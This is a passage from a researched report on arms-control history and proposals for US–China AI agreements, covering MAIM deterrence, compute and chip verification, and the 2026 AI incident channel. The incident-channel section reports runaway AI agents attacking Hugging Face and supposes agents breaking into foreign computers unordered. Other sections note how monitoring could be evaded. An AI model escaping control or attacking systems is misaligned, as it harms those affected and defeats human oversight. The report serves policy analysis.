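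Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Letting inspectors in is riskier when a technology is highly integrated, because they may learn about many other weapons and commercial products. This risk is greater at a drone factory than at a nuclear plant, where inspectors learn little about a country's tanks.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none: warships, aircraft, artillery |
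| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with close inspection: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites after 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Rockets became easier to control. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters at the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both kinds of site to verify a freeze. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States then stopped asking for inspectors, a change Coe and Vaynman credit to better satellites. Both the clearer differences between missiles and space rockets and the better satellites probably mattered, since sharper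 photographs help distinguish the two only if they look different.

Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit as the uses of satellites grew. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, but by the 1970s spacecraft designed for repairs could also serve as weapons, and armies and companies had come to depend on satellites for many purposes. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could reveal too much sensitive information. Talks on these weapons failed again in the late 1980s, even as the United States and the Soviet Union were accepting inspectors for their missiles.

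Nuclear power shows that states can accept close inspection. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets under the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. But they raised no military worries beyond the civilian nuclear programme, and they saw that inspections could assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

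The 29 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests. Only two are in the group with the best prospects, and one of them, early satellites, rests on the 1967 ban on orbiting bombs, which were poor weapons anyway. Biotechnology is in the dead zone but has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count this case as support for their theory because the treaty has serious verification problems. Their criticism of the treaty is fair, but a theory is hard to disprove if both failures and weak successes count as support for it.

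Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, as do Shaw, Herzog and Potter in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026). Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting observable conduct rather than the technology itself, as the American pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests does. But other countries can then respond only after the damage is done.

### Criteria from past attempts

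Scharre and Lamberth survey attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They ask whether states want a limit and whether those states could make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting the political order. A workable limit needs a clear line, armed forces able to obey it, some way to check compliance, and agreement among enough countries.

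| Criterion | Where it helped | Where it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Bombs in orbit, which had little | Multiple warheads, which had a lot |
| Horribleness | Poison gas | Most cyberattacks, which kill nobody |
| Clear line | Lasers designed to blind | Space weapons, which have no agreed definition |
| Ability to obey | Peacetime limits on missile launchers | Wartime rules on bombing cities |
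| Ability to check | Missile silos | Hidden computer code |
| Number of countries | Two in 1972 | Many for cyber weapons |

When states decide whether to give up a weapon, its military value usually matters more than the suffering it causes. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have renounced chemical weapons much more widely because they are less useful militarily.

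Complete bans have generally held better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed only military targets. Lamberth and Scharre describe how German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler began the Blitz. A rule like this is fragile because a lost crew can break it by accident. The complicated American–Soviet treaties held better, but they bound only two countries and applied in peacetime.

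Fear of retaliation affected compliance more than whether a limit was legally binding, which made little difference. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Limits on cyber weapons are harder to sustain through fear of retaliation because attackers are hard to identify.

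The criteria are a useful checklist but not a tested theory, since Scharre and Lamberth drew them partly from the same cases the criteria are used to explain. Deciding what counts as success is also hard. Scharre and Lamberth list anti-satellite weapons as an example of unspoken restraint between the superpowers, although both had built and tested them.

### Obstacles to thinking

All of this assumes that governments know what a weapon does and what they want from a limit, which is often untrue when the weapon is new.

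Secrecy is one recurring obstacle. In 1945 it kept the American air staff from planning how to use the atomic bomb, and in 1946 it kept scientists from properly debating how long the monopoly would last. Governments still say little about their cyber weapons or their weapons in orbit. Secrecy probably harms work on verification more than deterrence theory, because Schelling could study surprise attack with invented numbers, but nobody can design an inspection without knowing what inspectors would look for. Secrecy also makes it harder to learn from earlier agreements. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that so few Soviet records are available that historians struggle to judge whether negotiations succeeded.

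Another obstacle is lack of experience with the weapons, which left nuclear strategists relying on models. Scharre and Lamberth point out that people did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or the atomic bomb until someone used them. Before a weapon is used, a government may also refuse to give it up simply because it might turn out to be valuable. Cyber weapons are a partial exception because states use them constantly, but researchers see only the operations that become public.

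Rivals may also lack a shared vocabulary. American and Russian diplomats have argued about cyber rules for decades while meaning different things by "security". The meaning of "stability" is also disputed. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that Washington uses the word to mean preserving an international order that Moscow and Beijing want to change. Better definitions would do little to resolve that dispute, because it is about aims. During the Cold War, some American officials hoped that arms talks would teach Soviet leaders to think about nuclear weapons as Americans did. In *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, Payne (2020) recounts that the strategist Colin Gray thought this hope foolish because the two countries had such different histories and goals.

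A country that is ahead has less reason to think about limits. General Groves expected the atomic monopoly to last twenty years, and Nixon would not trade away the American lead in multiple warheads. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) reports that George W. Bush's administration considered formal arms control dangerous if it got in the way of weapons the United States needed. A country that is behind worries that a limit will keep it there. Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider limits until it has caught up. Agreement should therefore be easiest when countries are nearly equal, as with long-range missiles around 1970. But a leader may also sign a treaty that protects its lead, as with the naval limits on Japan.

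Finally, many experts depend on the programmes they study. Wilson makes this charge against the theorists of stability. Opponents of arms control make a similar charge against its supporters. In a foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026), Payne accuses a "well-funded American arms control industry" of being invested in its own myths. Dodge's paper also received funding from two foundations. Funding does not show that any of these people are wrong. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the people who can see the facts often work for the weapons programmes, and outsiders cannot easily check their conclusions.

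### Does arms control work only where nobody needs it?

Gray thought that technical explanations of this kind missed the main point. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that countries arm because they are hostile, and that the same hostility stops them from accepting limits that matter. Once they become friendly, they can agree easily, but the limits no longer matter much. He concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant" (quoted by Payne). According to LibraryCat's summary, his evidence included the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the American–Soviet talks from 1969, which he thought had merely reflected the state of relations between the countries.

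His followers apply the argument to the present. Trachtenberg observes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms-control agreements with Britain or France, and thinks that Russia and China will not accept meaningful ones. Dodge adds that the United States tends to obey treaties while its rivals break them when convenient. She points out that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces after the 1972 agreements, when many Americans had expected restraint.

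Jervis gives the main reply. He argues that the reciprocal fear of attack that Schelling described can drive even an aggressive state into a war it does not want, so bitter enemies still share an interest in removing that fear. He notes that the enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas. But he accepts part of Gray's case, since he thinks the progress of the late 1980s owed more to political change inside the Soviet Union than to new technology or clever ideas.

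Hostile states may also sign agreements to hold a rival back, as Maurer argues. Political conditions other than hostility matter too. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* describes the argument of Vaynman's 2026 book that a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible by creating uncertainty. That would fit the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which followed Gorbachev's rise to power.

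Gray's theory explains the timing of agreements better than their content. Relations between Washington and Moscow help explain why the two governments accepted inspectors in 1987 but not in 1983. Those relations do not explain why the governments could limit missiles but not anti-satellite weapons in 1979, or why the anti-satellite talks failed again when relations were much warmer.

Agreements between friendly states can also become important later, if relations worsen. The American and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea agreement at a cordial summit in 1972, but it proved most useful in the tense autumn of 1983. Negotiating can have lasting effects too. ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, reports that even critics of Cold War arms control admitted that negotiations reduced suspicion and helped each side understand the other's concerns. But an agreement must still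 be in force when the countries need it. New START expired four years into the war in Ukraine, and the United States and Russia had not negotiated a replacement.

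## Which deterrence, verification and confidence-building ideas exist for AI?

No agreement limits the AI systems that the United States or China may build, but researchers and officials have started developing the ideas that such an agreement would need. The ideas for verification are the most detailed, although few of the methods are ready to use. The ideas for deterrence rest mainly on one disputed theory. The United States and China have begun to cooperate only on confidence-building, and have left most details open.

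### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out the best-known theory of deterrence for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War phrase "mutual assured destruction". The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Nuclear deterrence mostly aims to stop a rival from using a weapon, whereas MAIM aims to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, an AI system far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

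The argument goes like this:

1. A government that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence would have two fears. The rival might control the system and use it to dominate other countries, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
2. The rival's project would be easy to damage, because it would depend on large data centres, a great deal of electricity and a fairly small number of skilled people.
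3. The government would probably find out about the project in time, through spies, satellites or hacked networks.
4. It would then sabotage the project before the rival could finish.
5. Each government knows that its rivals would do this, so none of them tries to race ahead alone.

A government could start with sabotage that looks like an ordinary technical fault. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally to bombing the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position, even if their leaders don't realise it. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to avoid false alarms.

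The theory depends on how likely the rival is to succeed and how much a government would lose by sabotaging it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a government would lose 100 units if its rival succeeded, and sabotage has an even chance of stopping the rival. If the government would lose 20 units through retaliation and reduced trade if it sabotaged the rival, sabotage is worthwhile only when the rival is at least 40 per cent likely to succeed, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 equals 20. If it would lose 60 units because sabotage might start a war, sabotage is not worthwhile even if the rival is certain to succeed.

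Critics doubt that a government could estimate the rival's chances well enough. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new system or answering customers' questions. They also can't detect a better algorithm. A government that misjudges the rival's chances will either act too late or attack a project that was no threat. Supporters reply that spies need only a rough idea of progress, and that AI companies employ too many people to keep a large project secret. This is plausible for companies as they are now, but a government that expected sabotage would tighten their security.

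It is also unclear what would justify sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps and the same system may be useful for medicine and for war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI systems that do AI research with little human help, since each generation could then speed up work on the next. But companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so there may be no obvious moment when this begins. Supporters answer that a vague line can still deter, because a cautious government will stay well away from it. But deterrence also requires a government to believe that it will be left alone if it holds back, and holding back offers less protection if ordinary progress might look like a bid for dominance.

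The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Sabotage is also likely to work better early than late, so each side might hurry to act first, much as in Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar. Supporters reply that the danger comes from the race itself, not from describing it. They also point out that Stuxnet wrecked Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so that case is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to an attack.

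Sabotage might not delay an AI project for long either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a figure of about four months for the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. If the owner had spare chips and a copy of the system elsewhere, destroying the building might set the project back by only a few months.

The theory also reverses part of Wohlstetter's advice. He wanted forces that could survive an attack, but MAIM works only while AI projects remain easy to damage. Every government has a reason to bury, spread out or hide its data centres, and any of these steps would weaken the deterrent. Supporters can answer that burying a large data centre would take years and would itself alarm rivals.

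MAIM is at about the stage nuclear deterrence had reached in 1946, when Brodie had explained the logic but nobody had studied whether the bombers would survive. It needs similar studies of what each side could detect, how much damage it could do and how fast a project could recover. MAIM also does not cover attacks that use existing AI, such as a cyberattack planned with AI's help. Governments still rely on the same threats and defences against those as against any other cyberattack, and have the same trouble proving who was responsible.

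### What could inspectors count?

The planners of 1946 built their scheme around uranium because nothing could replace it and it was fairly easy to find. Proposals for AI mostly start from compute, the chips and processing time used to train or run AI systems. Advanced chips are easier to track than software, which is easy to copy and hide. Few companies can make these chips, and a large AI project needs thousands of them, along with buildings, cooling and power.

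*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews how the United States and China might check on each other when either might put much money and skill into cheating. It considers how a country could show where its AI chips are, that it is not using them for a very large training run, and that the AI system it submits for testing is the one it really uses.

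One proposal is to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. A hidden data centre may be hard to find, and developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres train one system together. The chips also pass through a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch. Export controls help by concentrating the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

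The simplest way to locate chips is to send inspectors to count them and then install cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method is to estimate each chip's location by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip could delay its reply to seem further away, but it could not seem nearer. The check fails if somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another machine could then reply in its place.

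Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing how they are being used. One solution, similar to an audit, is for the data centre to record every job and for inspectors to check a sample. The operator then has to show that too little processing time is left over for a forbidden run.

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 2 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm jobs that used 6 million of them, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a violation. But if two data centres each had 1.2 million unexplained chip-hours and could train a system together, they could break the limit even though each had passed its own audit. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips.

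Inspectors could check the records by rerunning some of the jobs and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a system together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a system that answers questions mainly sends out text. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes. A full update to a system with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes, although developers can compress it. Engineers could link chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a large training run.

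These methods vary a good deal in how soon a government could use them:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at data centres | Available now | Countries have to let inspectors in |
| Chips that prove their location | Needs new chips or an added processor, with better security | A stolen key defeats it |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Such a data centre would be hard to create |
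| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably needs only small changes to existing technology | Better distributed training could get round it |
| A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | One version could probably be ready to fit in under two years | It has to withstand attack by a state |
| Testing AI systems inside secure hardware | Basic versions soon | Existing chips may not be secure enough, and the tests themselves are immature |
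| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Available now, and used in other fields | People have to be willing to talk |

Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think developers could probably train the systems of the time to do this with a few years' work, but that it might be extremely difficult with much more capable ones.

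Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they needed to do so very soon, although the great majority of the methods require years of research first. Verification could start before that research is finished because inspectors can often substitute for the missing technology, but governments have usually found inspectors the hardest part of verification to accept. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support for an agreement, so their conclusion is more about what is technically possible than what governments are likely to allow.

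Some of the work has to begin well before any treaty. Inspectors may later have to track down every chip sold before governments start keeping records, and engineers have to design secure processors before factories can install them. Much of this work would also help governments enforce their own laws, so it could be useful even if no treaty follows.

### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

Governments want to limit dangerous abilities, but compute is only a rough guide to them, because the same amount of compute produces better systems as researchers improve their methods. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, then after three years a fixed limit would allow a system that would have needed eight times the limit at the start. Finke notes that even a limit below the amount developers commonly use would not stop progress, because better algorithms and training data would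 still improve systems.

Daley points out that a reasoning model, which spends more processing time on each problem, can gain new abilities without another training run. A treaty that counts only the compute used in training would not cover these gains, much as the 1972 freeze on launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Extending the treaty to everyday use would require monitoring far more computers, including those that companies use to serve customers.

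Daley still thinks training runs are worth monitoring for now, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of power and leaves evidence before anyone can use the finished system. He treats large runs as a warning sign that governments would have to replace as the technology changes.

Countries would also need a way to change or end a limit on compute. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set out the exact conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mostly deal with what happens if a country wants to leave early. An AI treaty might need to address both, because countries would lose the benefits of better AI if a limit lasted too long.

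It is hard to find a condition for continuing AI development that is both accurate and easy to verify. Everybody can tell when a fixed period has ended, but AI may not be any safer by then. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with its conclusions, and companies would have a strong financial reason to meet the panel's conditions without reducing the danger. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely continue. The limit would then rise in steps.

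He would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. His example is a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to match the leading members. Four months is about as long as the fastest data centre took to build, so members would have some chance of keeping their lead. The notice period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. It would also give the remaining members little time to respond if a leading AI power withdrew.

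### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Inspectors learn secrets as they check compliance, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified in other kinds of arms control. Daley argues that AI could worsen this trade-off, because tools that detect cheating can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data.

He imagines a fairly modest agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let a joint body check the records. Neither would have to stop training. This would suit both countries if each mainly feared being taken by surprise, but not if one expected to turn a small lead into a permanent one. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so American support for the agreement would depend largely on whether leaders in Washington think such a lead could last.

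The records might show only how many hours each group of chips had run. But a rival could combine them with satellite photographs, power use, job advertisements and published research to work out how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, how reliable the country's chips are, or how quickly it could expand in an emergency. The rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

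Daley describes a circle:

1. A government fears what a rival could learn, so it provides less data.
2. Less data leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access.
4. Wider access would expose more secrets, so the first government becomes even more reluctant.

He writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement." For example, suppose that a government will release monthly records until they have given away 20 units of secrets. With the old tools, each record reveals 1 unit and adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catching a cheat, so the government releases 20 records and the chance reaches 40 per cent. With new tools, each record adds 3 percentage points but also reveals 3 units, so the government releases only six records and the chance falls to 18 per cent.

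The result depends on whether detection or the discovery of secrets improves faster. If the new tools had found 3 points of detection in each record but no extra secrets, the chance would have risen to 60 per cent. Daley has shown that better monitoring can backfire, but not that it usually will.

His first remedy is to design monitoring so that it reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The country under inspection should also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody knows whether this would work for a whole agreement against a determined state. This design also would not stop a rival's spies from gathering information in other ways.

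Daley's second proposal is to hold joint technical trials before governments take fixed positions. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud-computing companies and independent scientists would test what each monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. The testers would agree in advance on what kind of cheating to look for, disclose who was funding them and have others replicate the results. A panel with security clearance could handle the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without revealing how to evade the system.

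The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades on preparation, but Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for that. He wants short rounds of tests that participants can revise, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. The finished verification system would also need to be fast, because discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the AI would be too late to prevent the most important step.

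Trials seem the most useful next step, because they would replace guesses about detection and leaks with measurements. They may be harder to arrange than the seismologists' trials, which mostly used signals from earthquakes, because an AI trial needs chips and code that belong to someone. Participants could begin with old chips and published AI systems. This would reveal less sensitive information but make the test less realistic.

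### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The first US–China understanding about military AI came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recounts in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

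The statement is a norm and not a treaty, and neither country can check that the other is following it. It also leaves a large gap, because a person could make the final decision after AI had identified the supposed attack, estimated how much time was left and recommended a response. Lonergan warns that using AI more widely in military forces and decisions creates new risks even if neither government gives AI control of its nuclear weapons.

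Neither side gave up much by making the statement, since leaders have little reason to want a computer to make this decision for them. The ban on bombs in orbit also required little sacrifice. The statement still has some value, because a government that later automated the decision would be breaking a public promise.

### The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials favoured the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

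On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials proposed a regular dialogue that would also let each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, this round of trade talks included the two sides' first dialogue on AI under their trade arrangements. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the proposed dialogue in Washington later that week.

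The two governments published slightly different versions, which ChinaTechNews.com quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026):

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To discuss "risks and benefits related to SI" | To discuss "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
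| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. This matters less than the old dispute over "information security", because here both governments seem to mean the same thing. However, most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who read "SI incident" that way might not report a serious failure of an ordinary system.

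The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting added that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". This goes well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer.

Lonergan argues that people should judge the agreement as a confidence-building measure. She does not count it as arms control because it does not restrain either country's AI programme, change the balance between them, or provide any means of verification or enforcement. It might qualify under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition if it made war less likely. She thinks Cold War experience can help show what such measures might achieve, but that both the rivalry and the technology bring new problems. One problem is that Chinese officials also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, so the two governments may not agree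 on which dangers to discuss.

At the same summit, the two countries also promised to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system on a warship or aircraft caused an incident, officers might use that military channel instead of the AI safety channel. The governments would need to decide in advance which one to use, or each might wait for a message on a different channel.

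### What counts as an AI incident?

When the U.S. and Chinese governments announced the AI channel, they had no public list of events that would call for a message, like the one in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. By mid-November they had not publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

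Bessent gave the examples of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaping control and non-state groups launching attacks. In the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he also discusses an attack by runaway agents on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI software, and blames OpenAI's management. A company may therefore know about an incident long before its government does, so the channel will work only if companies report quickly.

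*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that China and the United States first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which behaviour shows that a system is seriously out of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what to do if a country failed to report. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian that the two sides had left specific questions for November because time was short in September.

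The channel would be most useful if an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers without anyone ordering it to, or a Chinese agent did the same to American computers. The victim might reasonably think a government was attacking. A quick message could explain what had happened and help the victim stop the agent. Johnson similarly used the hotline in 1967 to explain the movements of American aircraft, which Soviet ships could watch. China could not easily check an American claim that an agent had acted by itself, and a government could use that claim to excuse a deliberate attack. The company's records might settle the matter, but they could expose its secrets.

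Governments have less reason to report an incident that the other country has not noticed. If a dangerous system escaped from a laboratory but had not yet reached another country, a warning would reveal both the failure and how capable the system was. Governments would probably accept a duty to report only incidents that could harm the other country more readily than a duty to report every loss of control. But the narrower duty would miss some of the early failures from which both countries could learn most.

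### Did the November exchange take place?

There is no public confirmation that the US-China dialogue on AI has met. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not say when it would first meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). On 10 November Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced systems and set up a direct channel for alerts.

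Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase does not specify what either country would have to do. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to keep the American lead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

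A conversation between presidents also differs from the exchange they had promised, in which officials would work through details. On 24 November, a caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which overlaps with Bessent's interest in testing.

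### Other international efforts

Wider efforts have mostly produced voluntary principles. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than fifty countries have endorsed, though China has not. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of international summits on the same subject. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human orders, under the convention that also bans blinding lasers. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it, but limited both to non-military uses. These bodies include many countries outside the talks between Washington and Beijing. The incident channel, however, depends on those two governments, which have yet to explain publicly when they would use it.

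## Does this history apply to AI, and how much time does it leave?

Many ideas for AI agreements, including MAIM and joint trials of monitoring, come from nuclear history. Critics think AI has too little in common with nuclear weapons for these borrowed ideas to help. Even if the critics are wrong, nuclear agreements took years to work out, and AI can change a great deal in a few months.

### Norms, experts and accidents

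In a 2019 article, the legal scholar Maas asked whether states could control military AI, and drew three conclusions from the nuclear record:

1. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions.
2. Organised communities of experts can get arms control started.
3. Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", which happen when the parts of a complicated system interact in ways nobody foresaw.

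The evidence for the second conclusion is mixed. American experts helped persuade their own government to seek limits on missile defences, but their influence on Moscow is much harder to show. Experts can probably do more to help a government that is already seeking an agreement than to persuade a government to want one.

Maas's third and perhaps most useful conclusion is that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate, which is a problem for the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024. If accidents come from the way a system's parts interact, a person who approves the last step may not catch the error. When Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian rocket for a possible attack in 1995, President Yeltsin still had the final decision, but the information reaching him was wrong.

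### The Asilomar process

Shaw and colleagues want governments and companies to practise "anticipatory arms control", seeking restraint before a technology is put to military use or becomes hard to restrict. Companies can release new AI systems faster than governments can write rules, and restraint gets harder once nuclear planners or biology laboratories rely on those systems. Existing forums are slow to respond. At the 2026 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all mention of AI from the draft text but still failed to agree on a final document.

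The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, held the first meeting of a project called the Asilomar process on 8–9 April 2026 in Pacific Grove, California. More than 100 people attended from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and the AI industry. The project is named after a 1975 conference in the same town, where biologists discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms.

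The process covers nuclear and biological weapons. Shaw and colleagues think most of the danger lies between two better-known fears, that AI will wipe out humanity and that it will help a poorly equipped terrorist build a bomb. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome an obstacle in designing a weapon. It might also convince leaders in a crisis that they have a brief chance to gain an advantage, adding to the temptation to strike first that worried Schelling.

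After the meeting, the organisers published seven principles:

- AI must protect human survival.
- People must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Rules for AI must support non-proliferation and strategic stability.
- AI developers must help to anticipate risks.
- Anyone using AI to monitor agreements must do so responsibly and ethically.
- Countries from around the world must have a part in governing AI.
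- AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

Most of these are too general to check, and the second has the weakness that Maas identified. The fourth goes further than the nuclear norms did because it gives private companies a duty. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed continuing the process, but this does not commit them to any particular limit.

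The Martin Center is due to run a second conference in April 2027 with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the UN institute UNIDIR. UNIDIR also has a permanent centre on AI, peace and security, which could keep the work going between conferences (UNIDIR 2026). Shaw and colleagues take inspiration from the Pugwash meetings, which were most useful when scientists met repeatedly in private with people the Soviet leaders trusted. The next conference's success may therefore depend more on who comes from China than on the wording of the principles.

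Arms control for AI could reasonably start with nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that concern about AI has already led to modest progress in reducing nuclear risks without formal treaties. It suggests that agreements on AI's role in nuclear forces may be easier to reach than ones on AI or nuclear weapons in general.

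### Is there anything to count?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapon. Arms control worked by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose capability. The same system might write a legal brief in the morning, draft fraudulent emails at noon and help design a protein that evening, and an inspector would see the same computers all day. They think that computing time, trained AI systems, engineers and electricity are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, an AI system made by the company Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the paper containing this argument.)

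Shaw and colleagues partly agree. They too think AI fits poorly with treaties that limit things states can define and count, so they want to influence developers' choices early.

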